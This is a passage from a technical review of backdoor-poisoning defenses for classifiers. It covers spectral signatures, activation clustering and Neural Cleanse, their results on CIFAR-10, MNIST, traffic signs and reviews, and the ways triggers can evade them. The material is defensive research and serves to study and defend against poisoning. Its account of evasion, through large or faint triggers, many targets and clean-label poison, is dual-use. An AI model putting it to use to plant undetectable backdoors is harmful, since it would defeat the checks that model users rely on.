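| 5% | $\sqrt{120} \approx 11.0$ |
| 1% | $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ |

The guarantee weakens as the poison becomes rarer, because a small group adds little variance unless it is very far from the rest of the data. This favors the attacker, who chooses the poisoning rate. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the method may still work at shorter distances.

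The published measurements suggest that the method can work at smaller separations than its lemma requires. For two of their backdoors, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison moved the class average and how much the representations varied. The figures fit a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. If so, the mean representation of planes labeled as birds was about $4.0\sigma$ from that of real birds, and the mean for cars labeled as cats was about $5.6\sigma$ from that of real cats. The lemma requires $8.1\sigma$ at this poisoning rate, but the method still removed 493 of the 500 planes and all the cars.

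### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main tests, Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. The triggers were a single pixel, a small X or a small L, in a random color and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, which they call 5% and 10%, and removed suspects once. Some of the results:

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Left after removal | Attack success before | Attack success after | Network trained on clean data |
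|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (planes) | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird (planes) | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat (cars) | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 0 | 99.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last column shows how often a network without a backdoor mislabels the same triggered images as the target class. A perfect repair would reduce attack success to about that level, and the method came within one percentage point of it in every row. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% despite the lost images.

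The weakest result is in the first row, where the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned planes, yet attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The remaining images were presumably too few to teach the new network the backdoor. Hayase, Kong and colleagues later found in *SPECTRE* (2021) that a one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 stops working when the number of poisoned images falls to around 64. A user cannot assume that 57 missed images would be harmless with every trigger, since the glasses in the 2017 face recognition attack worked with that many.

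The variance formula may explain the weak row. With 500 poisoned planes, the gap between the groups adds an activation variance of roughly 380, while the real birds' most variable direction has a variance of about 285. If the gap stays the same size and the attacker adds only 250 planes, the extra variance drops to about 210. The top direction may then reflect mostly differences among the birds. For the cars labeled as cats, the poison's contribution is still the largest by the same estimate, and the method did better there.

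Tran and colleagues also tested whether a naturally varied class would hide the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and either labeled cars with a trigger as pets or labeled pets with a trigger as cars. At most six poisoned images remained after cleaning in any run, and the attack then succeeded no more than 0.3% of the time. Results were similar with a second kind of network, VGG, but only with 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to plant a backdoor.

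Tran and colleagues took the representation from the second-to-last block of the network because using that layer removed the most poisoned images on average. A real user could not make this comparison without knowing which images are poisoned. But Tran and colleagues report that many of the later layers worked, so the choice probably did not decide the outcome.

The poisoning rate mattered more in later tests. Hayase and colleagues used the same threat model and network design, with trucks labeled as deer and a one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures reduced attack success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, attack success fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the method had removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in a smaller class. In several of the original tests with 250 poisoned images, the method had removed all of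 them, so the number at which it fails must depend on the trigger and the pair of classes.

Hayase and colleagues trace the failure to the clean examples, which vary far more in some directions than in others and often vary little in the direction that separates them from the poison. The top direction then misses the poison, even though the two groups are distinct. The method they propose, SPECTRE, first estimates the covariance of the clean examples with statistics that tolerate some corruption. It then rescales the representations so that the clean examples vary about equally in all directions, which makes the poison's direction stand out. With this change, attack success was at most 0.1% in all three cases.

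### Splitting each class in two with activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from a similar observation. A poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign get the same answer from the backdoored network, but for different reasons. The network recognizes features of a speed-limit sign in one, and features of a stop sign plus the trigger in the other. The activations should show the difference. Instead of scoring each example along one direction, their method sorts every class into two clusters:

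1. Train a network on the received data and run all the training examples through it.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer and group them by class.
3. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that looks for components of the data that are as statistically independent of one another as possible.
4. Split each class in two with 2-means clustering. This places two centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
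5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The third step shortens the vectors because distances become less informative when vectors have very many entries. Chen and colleagues found that independent component analysis worked better than principal component analysis, which, like spectral signatures, keeps the directions of greatest variance. Reducing to 6 or 14 numbers instead of 10 made little difference. Adding activations from earlier layers worsened the detection of poisoned digits.

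The first activation clustering experiment used backdoors planted in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner. Triggered images of each digit were labeled as the next digit up, so all ten classes were targets. Clustering can handle this because it examines each class separately. With 10% of the data poisoned, it correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poison or non-poison. It had an F1 score of 99.96%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are poison with the share of the poison that the method flags, and is low if either is low.

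Clustering the raw pixels of the same images had an accuracy of 58.61% and an F1 score of only 15.80%. As with spectral signatures, the poison was much easier to find in the representation than in the images. When the attacker poisoned 33% of the data, the F1 score for clustering the raw pixels rose to 86.38%, but this was still worse than clustering the activations.

The second dataset came from LISA, a collection of U.S. traffic signs that Chen and colleagues reduced to five classes. The backdoor again made the model classify a stop sign with a Post-it note as a speed-limit sign. At poisoning rates of 15% and 33%, the method found every poisoned image and flagged no clean ones. Chen and colleagues could not test it at 10% or below because the model did not learn the backdoor at those rates.

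They also tested the method on text, using short movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attacker added a fixed signature to the end of positive reviews and labeled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, detection was again perfect.

Like the "pets" experiment, the last tests used more varied classes. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Activation clustering separated the poison from the legitimate images, rather than the 7s from the 9s or one kind of poison from another, and reached an F1 score of 99.68%. It also found all the poison when they mixed stop signs and speed-limit signs into the class of warning signs, which includes signs as different as those for pedestrian crossings and road dips.

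Their explanation is that a poisoned example still looks like the class it was taken from, and the network must tell that class apart from the target class to do its ordinary job. The network never has to distinguish a 7 from a 9 when both carry the same label, so their activations stay close together. A plot of the merged class fits this explanation, with the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lying near the clean ones and well away from the 7s, 8s and 9s.

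### Deciding which cluster is the poison

The 2-means step splits every class into two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison. The scores above show that the split separates poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly when poison is present, but the user still needs to know which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests to identify them.

**Exclusionary reclassification.** The user trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the excluded examples. Let $l$ be the number of these examples it assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. She treats the cluster as poison if $l/p$ is below a threshold, normally 1. A network that never saw the poisoned stop signs will tend to classify them as stop signs.

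The user can compare the relative sizes of the clusters in each class. If the attacker has poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should contain about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. The user needs to estimate the largest share the attacker could have poisoned, and she flags any cluster smaller than that.

The **silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. A high score suggests that the class contains two groups, and the user assumes the smaller one is poison.

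Chen and colleagues applied all three to poisoned and clean versions of the same classes. Each cell below gives the poisoned value, then the clean one.

| Class | Reclassification score $l/p$ | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digits 7 to 9, merged | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
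| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0.00 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Reclassification was right every time, with a wide margin on both sides of the threshold, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. It requires at least one more full training run. The other two tests, which use cluster sizes and silhouette scores, need less computation but are less reliable. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, while the clean merged digits split 30 to 70, so a user who allowed for 30% poison could hardly tell the two cases apart by size. Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently had higher silhouette scores than the same classes without poison, but for the warning signs both scores are 0.09. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on these same datasets, and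 add that ideally a user would set it with a trusted clean dataset. The silhouette test therefore brings back some of the need for clean data that the method was supposed to remove.

A user can also inspect the clusters before acting. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest averaging each cluster into one picture or arranging small copies of its images in a mosaic. In the poisoned class "0", one cluster averages to a zero and the other to a nine. For reviews, they extract each cluster's most characteristic words, which for one cluster of 479 supposedly negative reviews included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

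Once the user has found the poisoned examples, she can delete them and retrain from scratch, as in spectral signatures. Chen and colleagues also offer a quicker repair, in which she relabels the poisoned examples with their source class and continues training on them. The network then learns that a stop sign with a sticker is a stop sign. They tried this on a digit classifier with 33% of its training data poisoned. On a mix of clean and triggered test digits, the classifier's error rate was between 31% and 35% for every class before the repair, and at most 1.6% afterward. The repair took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full training set. The repair requires correct labels, and exclusionary reclassification suggests only one source class for each cluster, so a cluster with several sources would need more work.

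### What the methods assume about the poison

Under both threat models, the attacker can alter or add training examples almost freely. The methods depend on further assumptions, some of which are easy to miss because all the test attacks satisfied them.

One assumption is that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. The lemma requires $\varepsilon < 1/2$, and the size and silhouette tests treat the smaller cluster as the poison. An attacker who supplies most of the examples for a rare class could violate this assumption, but it is mild in most settings. Exclusionary reclassification does not depend on it directly, since it can test either cluster.

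Spectral signatures also needs an upper bound on the amount of poison. The user loses clean data if she sets the bound too high, and if she sets it too low, the method cannot remove all the poison even with perfect scores. If she allows for 250 poisoned images and the attacker adds 500, the method removes 375 examples from the class and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, 125 poisoned images were enough for a one-pixel backdoor to succeed 63% of the time. Activation clustering needs such a bound only for the relative size test.

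A more serious assumption is that the poisoned examples come from other classes and carry wrong labels. Tran and colleagues describe the poison as mislabeled when they explain why it should separate, and Chen and colleagues include a source class in their definition of a successful backdoor. If a poisoned example belongs to its labeled class, the argument that it resembles a different class no longer applies, and exclusionary reclassification would have no wrong label to reveal. Neither paper's description of the attacker's powers rules out this kind of clean-label poisoning, in which the altered examples keep labels that look correct to a human.

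Finally, both methods assume that the poisoned and clean examples of a class are separable in the network's representation. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call this assumption latent separability. Mądry, a co-author, was by then less optimistic than in 2018, when he, Tran and colleagues called spectral signatures a barrier to designing undetectable attacks. Chen and colleagues had also seen no obvious way around activation clustering, reasoning that the attacker would have to make poisoned examples resemble the target class inside a network whose architecture and training settings the user chooses. But an attacker who knows those choices, as *Spectral Signatures* assumes, can train a similar network and experiment on it. From 2019, attackers found ways to make the representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap.

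Separation can also fail against attacks that aren't designed to prevent it. Khaddaj and colleagues ran four ordinary attacks with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, and activation clustering changed the attack success rate by no more than one percentage point in any of them. Spectral signatures cut it from 50% to 10% in one case but left it above 70% in the others. These results suggest that the near-perfect detection reported in 2018 came from a favorable sample of tests, several of them on simple datasets. Hayase and colleagues also had poor results with clustering, but they used a simplified version that removed a random selection of examples from the suspicious cluster instead of all of them.

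Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defense has to make some assumption like latent separability. A trigger is a feature of the input that the model associates with a label, and so is every legitimate feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger although nobody tampered with the data. Without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a defender has no general way to tell a planted feature from a natural one. On this view, a defense can reasonably assume latent separability, as long as it holds for the attack the user faces.

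### Why a trained model is not enough

A model recipient cannot apply these two methods directly, although Chen and colleagues mention people who take a trained model from a catalog among those at risk.

The user could still try spectral signatures with the received model and her own clean dataset. She can compute representations because she has the network, but every row of the matrix $M$ comes from a clean example, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and there is no gap between groups to add variance. The top direction $v$ reflects only how clean examples differ from one another, and the highest scores go to unusual but harmless images. Activation clustering fails in the same way, since it splits each clean class in two and neither half contains poison. Both methods can miss a working backdoor because no input in her dataset triggers it.

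The software also requires the training data. Chen and colleagues released their method as part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's open-source toolbox for machine learning security. Its documentation lists the classifier, the training inputs and their labels among the arguments of the activation defense.

Asking the trainer for the training data would not help much. In outsourced training, the user may have supplied the original data herself, and the trainer added the poisoned examples later. A malicious trainer can return the original set without them. Even if the user got the poisoned examples, the spectral signatures method ends with training a new network from scratch, which is the work she hired someone else to do. Repairing the model by relabeling the poisoned examples takes less computation, but she would still need those examples.

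Even some users who control the training cannot inspect the training data. Hayase and colleagues point out that SPECTRE, like the method it improves on, needs direct access to the corrupted training set, which privacy rules may prevent. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data, so the organizer can be exposed to poisoned data without holding the examples that these defenses examine.

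## Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse, May 2019

*Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2019, describes how a user who has only a finished model and clean data can construct an input that activates the backdoor, a technique called trigger reverse-engineering. For each label, she uses optimization to find the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to all inputs. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, she takes this as a sign of a backdoor.

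Of the four early defenses, Neural Cleanse describes the model recipient most fully. She has the model, a set of correctly labelled samples and some computing power, such as a rented graphics processor. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say she does not have the attacker's poisoned samples. She may not have the original training data either. She doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, a question fine-pruning left open. She wants to find out and, if it does, to identify the target label and trigger and make the backdoor harmless.

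Wang and colleagues give several reasons why the user may find it difficult to reject a suspicious model. She may depend on a particular model for transfer learning, or her task may be so unusual that no other trainer offers a model for it. Without the training data, she cannot retrain the model even if she can afford to.

Neural Cleanse also considered an easier test from the paper on the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger around particular neurons. The test checks whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean toward one label, which would then be the likely target. It consistently failed on Neural Cleanse's backdoored traffic sign model.

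### Shortcuts between classes

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. Moving every input into the region for label A normally requires large changes, because some inputs start far away. In a model with a backdoor that targets A, adding the trigger moves any input into A's region, so the necessary change is no larger than the trigger.

Let $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ be the smallest change that makes the model assign label $t$ to any input, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for $t$. Wang and colleagues expect that

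$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality almost follows from the definition of a backdoor, because the trigger is itself a change that sends inputs to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality holds only if the attacker chose a trigger much smaller than the change needed for any other label. The whole detection method depends on this condition, but nothing in the outsourced-training scenario guarantees it.

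### Searching for the smallest trigger

To run the search, the user needs a general formula for putting a trigger on an image. Wang and colleagues describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a color for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The triggered image $x' = A(x, m, \Delta)$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c},$$

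where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its color channel. If $m_{i,j} = 0$, the pixel keeps its original color, and if $m_{i,j} = 1$, the pattern replaces it completely. The attacks in *BadNets* used only these two values. Neural Cleanse also allows values in between, so that the optimizer can adjust the mask gradually.

For a label $y_t$, the user then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\, |m| \quad \text{for } x \in X,$$

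where $f$ is the received model and $X$ is the clean dataset. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the triggered images to $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, so a solid trigger has a norm equal to the number of pixels it covers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search favors small triggers over effective ones. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with the label $y_t$.

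The user repeats this search for every label and gets one candidate trigger per label. Every search should produce a working trigger, because a large enough change can turn almost any image into almost any class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which tests defenses on models that match images with text, reports that candidates from Neural Cleanse worked more than 99% of the time for both clean and backdoored classes. The method therefore judges candidates by size alone, which *Checkerboard* (2026) and other later attacks exploit.

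The search could take a long time for a user who lacked the computing power to train the model herself. For a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, each label took 14.6 seconds on average on one graphics processor, and the full search took 5.2 hours. For the largest models in the tests, it could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues found that the labels can be ranked quite well after only the early steps of each search. The user can therefore stop all the searches early and complete only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks, plus 100 random labels for comparison. This reduced the time for the 1,283-label model to 1.3 hours, with almost the same result.

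### Deciding which trigger is too small

The user now has a list of norms and has to decide whether the smallest is abnormal. An average and a standard deviation would be poor guides, because the outlier she is looking for would distort both. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation instead. Let $M$ be the median of the norms. The anomaly index of label $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{\big|\,|m_i| - M\,\big|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j \big|\,|m_j| - M\,\big|}.$$

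The denominator measures how far a typical label's norm lies from the median. The constant 1.4826 makes this distance comparable to a standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The user flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, since an unusually large norm does not suggest a backdoor.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose a model has ten labels, and the searches return masks with norms of 12, 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90, 95 and 100. The median is 83.5. The distances from it are 71.5, 13.5, 8.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 11.5 and 16.5, and their median is 7.5. The index of the first label is

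$$I_1 = \frac{83.5 - 12}{1.4826 \times 7.5} = \frac{71.5}{11.12} \approx 6.4,$$

so the user flags it. Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger and the first norm is 65. Neither median changes, and the index falls to $18.5 / 11.12 \approx 1.7$. The user misses the backdoor, although its label still has the smallest norm of the ten. With these numbers, she flags only norms below about 61.

The test also needs a reasonable number of labels. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the test can never flag a model with two classes. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the index is always $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$, however small one of the triggers is.

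### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues used the *BadNets* method to train four backdoored models, which recognized handwritten digits, German traffic signs and faces from two collections. The trigger in each was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. They also tested two backdoored face recognition models from the inventors of the Trojan Attack. One was triggered by a square and the other by a watermark of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the image. The attack success rate was at least 97% in all six models. The *BadNets* backdoors lowered clean accuracy by between 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points, and the Trojan Attack backdoors lowered it by about 6.

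The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean model of the same kind. In each backdoored model, the target label also had the smallest norm. The method clearly worked in these tests, although every trigger was small and every model had a single target label. The searches used the training images, but detection worked equally well with half of the test images.

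The method also flagged labels that were not targets, 23 in the 1,283-label face model and one in the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a serious problem, because a label with a small candidate trigger is easy to attack whether or not anyone planted a backdoor there. Repairing the falsely flagged labels reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the user also wants to know whether her trainer planted a backdoor, and false flags make that harder to tell.

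Wang and colleagues write that a data point above the threshold of 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier if the norms follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, about 2.3% of ordinary labels, or 29 of 1,283, would fall below the lower cutoff by chance. The 23 false flags are close to this figure, but the clean version of the same model had none. The norms are therefore probably not normally distributed, and the threshold is better seen as a rule of thumb that separated these twelve models.

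### How closely the reconstructions matched

The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' originals, with success rates above 97.5%, but did not always look like them. To compare how the network responded to the two, Wang and colleagues found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to each trigger. They then divided the number of neurons that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one, so a score of 1 means the groups are identical and 0 means they do not overlap.

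| Model | Labels | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

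In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the correct corner and looked roughly like the original white square, with some pixels missing or in other colors. The two can differ because the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and because the search removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

In the two Trojan Attack models, the reconstructed triggers looked different from the originals and appeared elsewhere in the image. One was about eleven times smaller than the original, and the other about six times smaller. Wang and colleagues explain that this attack strongly changes a few chosen neurons, with side effects on others, so many patterns besides the intended one can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the most compact of them.

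Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the one the attacker chose. This helps detection, because a model trained on a large trigger may respond equally well to a much smaller one. It can hurt repair, because the user may remove a trigger that the attacker never planned to use.

### Repair with a stand-in for the trigger

The user can test whether a repair has worked by using the reconstructed trigger in place of the attacker's, which she cannot do after fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger in three ways.

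The quickest defense is a filter, which leaves the model unchanged. The user finds the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and rejects any input that activates them above a certain level. When that level was set so that the filter rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.7% of the triggered images in the *BadNets* models, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

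The user can also prune the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. Unlike in fine-pruning, she ranks neurons by how much more they respond to images with that trigger than to clean ones, and prunes from the top of the ranking until the reconstructed trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points.

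The choice of layer mattered. In the 1,283-label face model, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning at most 8% of the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four *BadNets* models and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

Pruning failed on the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. After the user removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A user who tested the repair only with the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had mostly succeeded.

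The third option is unlearning, in which the user adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training set, added the trigger to a fifth of those images, and trained for one pass. For PubFig, which is small, they used the whole training set. They also repeated the procedure with the attacker's original trigger, which a real user would not have. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate with the original trigger, in percent.

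| Model | Before repair | Unlearning the reconstructed trigger | Unlearning the original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.8 / 0.3 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 90.1 / 0.2 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.9 / 0.0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.4 / 1.4 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.6 / 0.0 |
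| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 71.4 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 0.0 | 79.6 / 0.0 |

Unlearning gave the best results of the three. The reconstructed trigger was nearly as useful for it as the original, even in the two Trojan Attack models, where the triggers looked so different. But fine-tuning without any trigger had also worked on those two models, so they are weak evidence of how closely the reconstruction has to match the original. The *BadNets* models are better evidence because fine-tuning without a trigger had failed on them.

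The table measures success only with the trigger the attacker trained into the model. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues tested newer repairs and found that other patterns could still activate a backdoor more than 90% of the time after the original trigger had stopped working.

### The limits Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor that might defeat their method, including backdoors with complicated triggers. When they gave each pixel of the square a random color, the method still detected the backdoor in all four *BadNets* models, and unlearning reduced attack success to below 4.2%. Using triangles and checkerboards as triggers on traffic signs made no difference either.

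Larger triggers could escape detection. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's norm no longer stood out from those for the other labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. They proposed no fix for this, although they did for the three remaining cases.

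Nor could the method handle too many target labels. Wang and colleagues planted several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target label. Every additional target adds another small norm to the list, so each one stands out less. In the ten-label example above, suppose five labels have norms of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the others have 85, 88, 90, 95 and 100. The median is then 51.5, in the gap between the two groups, and every label is far from it. The smallest norm has an index of only 0.7. In the experiments, the test failed well before half of the labels were targets:

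| Model | Largest square detected, share of image | Most target labels detected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 18% | 3 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 19% | 8 of 43 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 39% | 375 of 1,283 |
| Faces (PubFig) | not reported | 24 of 65 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models with more labels tolerate larger triggers, because getting every input classified as one label takes a larger change when there are more labels. The face model fits this explanation. The traffic sign model has four times as many labels as the digit model but almost the same limit, so other properties of the data must matter too. The user cannot look up the limit for her own model. She could estimate it from the norms of the labels the attacker did not target, but she would not know which labels those are.

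When a model has many target labels, the outlier test fails, but the searches still find the correct triggers. On traffic signs, the reconstructed trigger for every target label still had a smaller norm than the trigger for any untargeted label. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious user inspect the reconstructed triggers herself, or unlearn the candidate trigger for every label without deciding which are real. When they unlearned all the candidates in a traffic sign model in which all 43 labels were targets, average attack success fell to 2.8%.

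An attacker can also give one target label several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine, each a white square in a different position, and each made the model predict the same traffic sign more than 90% of the time. One search finds only one trigger, so unlearning it leaves the others in place. They therefore repeated the whole procedure on the repaired model, and three rounds brought the success rate of all nine triggers below 5%. The user doesn't know how many rounds she needs, but she can continue until the test no longer flags the label.

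The last case is a backdoor that works only on inputs from certain source classes. The standard search looks for a change that moves more than 99% of all images into the target class. A trigger that works on one source class cannot do this alone, so the search finds a larger change and misses the shortcut. Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. They tested this on a digit classifier with a backdoor for a single pair, and they detected the backdoor and repaired the model.

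Searching all pairs multiplies the running time by the number of labels. For the face model with 1,283 labels, the search would take about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues mention a divide-and-conquer method that would reduce the factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they left evaluating it to future work.

The stop sign with the yellow square also involves a single source class, so this case is not unusual. The *BadNets* digit backdoor with ten targets would be even harder for Neural Cleanse, because each target had only one source class.

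### What the method assumes about the trigger

Neural Cleanse takes its attacker model from *BadNets* but has to assume a more limited attacker. The paper states most of the added assumptions explicitly, but in different places, and it mentions the most important one almost in passing.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Wang and colleagues introduce this assumption while explaining shortcuts, remarking in parentheses that a trigger should be reasonably small to avoid detection. "Small" means a low mask norm compared with the norms of the other labels, so whether a trigger counts as small depends on the model.

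The trigger formula also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern stamped on the image. The search uses one mask and one pattern for all inputs, so it cannot represent a trigger that changes from one image to the next, moves the image's existing pixels around, or is the style of the whole picture, like the computer-font digits in *Neural Trojans*. A stamped pattern might still activate such a backdoor, but only by accident.

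The paper's definition of a backdoor requires all inputs with the trigger to go to one target label. The source-class test relaxes this requirement, with the drawback already described. The outlier test works only if most labels are not targets, which is also part of the attack model.

Later reconstruction methods have relaxed some of these conditions but not removed them. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a U.S. intelligence research program on detecting backdoors in trained models. They call trigger reconstruction arguably the program's most successful approach, but they list among its assumptions that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect on the model's representations. The network can matter too, since Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse was often wrong on deeper networks, even with a fixed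 trigger covering only 3.5% of the image.

### Whether stealth keeps triggers small

Wang and colleagues assume that triggers are small, arguing that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid a large trigger because it is easier to see. This assumption is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign, where a driver or a maintenance crew might notice anything larger, but it has several weaknesses as a general rule.

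It is unclear who would notice the trigger. In outsourced training, the poisoned images stay with the trainer, so the user never sees them. A person could notice the trigger only later, when the attacker uses it. If a camera at an unattended door takes the picture, or the attacker uploads an image to an automated service, perhaps nobody looks at it. Stealth matters more to an attacker who has to get images past someone receiving the data, but Neural Cleanse isn't meant for that user.

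A trigger can also be large without being conspicuous. Chen and colleagues, whose 2017 attack on face recognition Wang and colleagues cite, explicitly aimed for triggers that people would find hard to notice. They tried faint patterns covering the whole image, ordinary glasses, and a combination of the two in which the glasses had 20% opacity in the poisoned training images but were fully visible when the attacker used the backdoor. The combined method worked more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images.

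*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger and colleagues, 2020), from the same Chicago laboratory as *Neural Cleanse*, used sunglasses, bandanas and other everyday objects as triggers. Neural Cleanse was one of four defenses that did not work as expected against these triggers.

A faint trigger can have a larger mask norm than a more visible one. Chen and colleagues blend a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ as $\alpha k + (1 - \alpha)x$, which is the Neural Cleanse formula with $m_{i,j} = \alpha$ at every pixel. The search can therefore represent a blended trigger exactly, but the trigger's norm is $\alpha$ times the number of pixels. At 20% opacity on a 32×32 traffic sign, the norm is about 205. A solid 14×14 square, at the limit of what the method detected, has a norm of 196. The faint pattern counts as the larger trigger, although a person would probably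 find the square much easier to spot.

The size of the attacker's trigger sets only an upper limit on the norm, since the search may find a smaller pattern that also works, as it did in the Trojan Attack models. But the search may not find one. *Checkerboard* spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, and the backdoored models had an anomaly index of only 0.96 and 1.12 on two image collections. The paper attributes this to the L1 penalty, which favors small, localized triggers.

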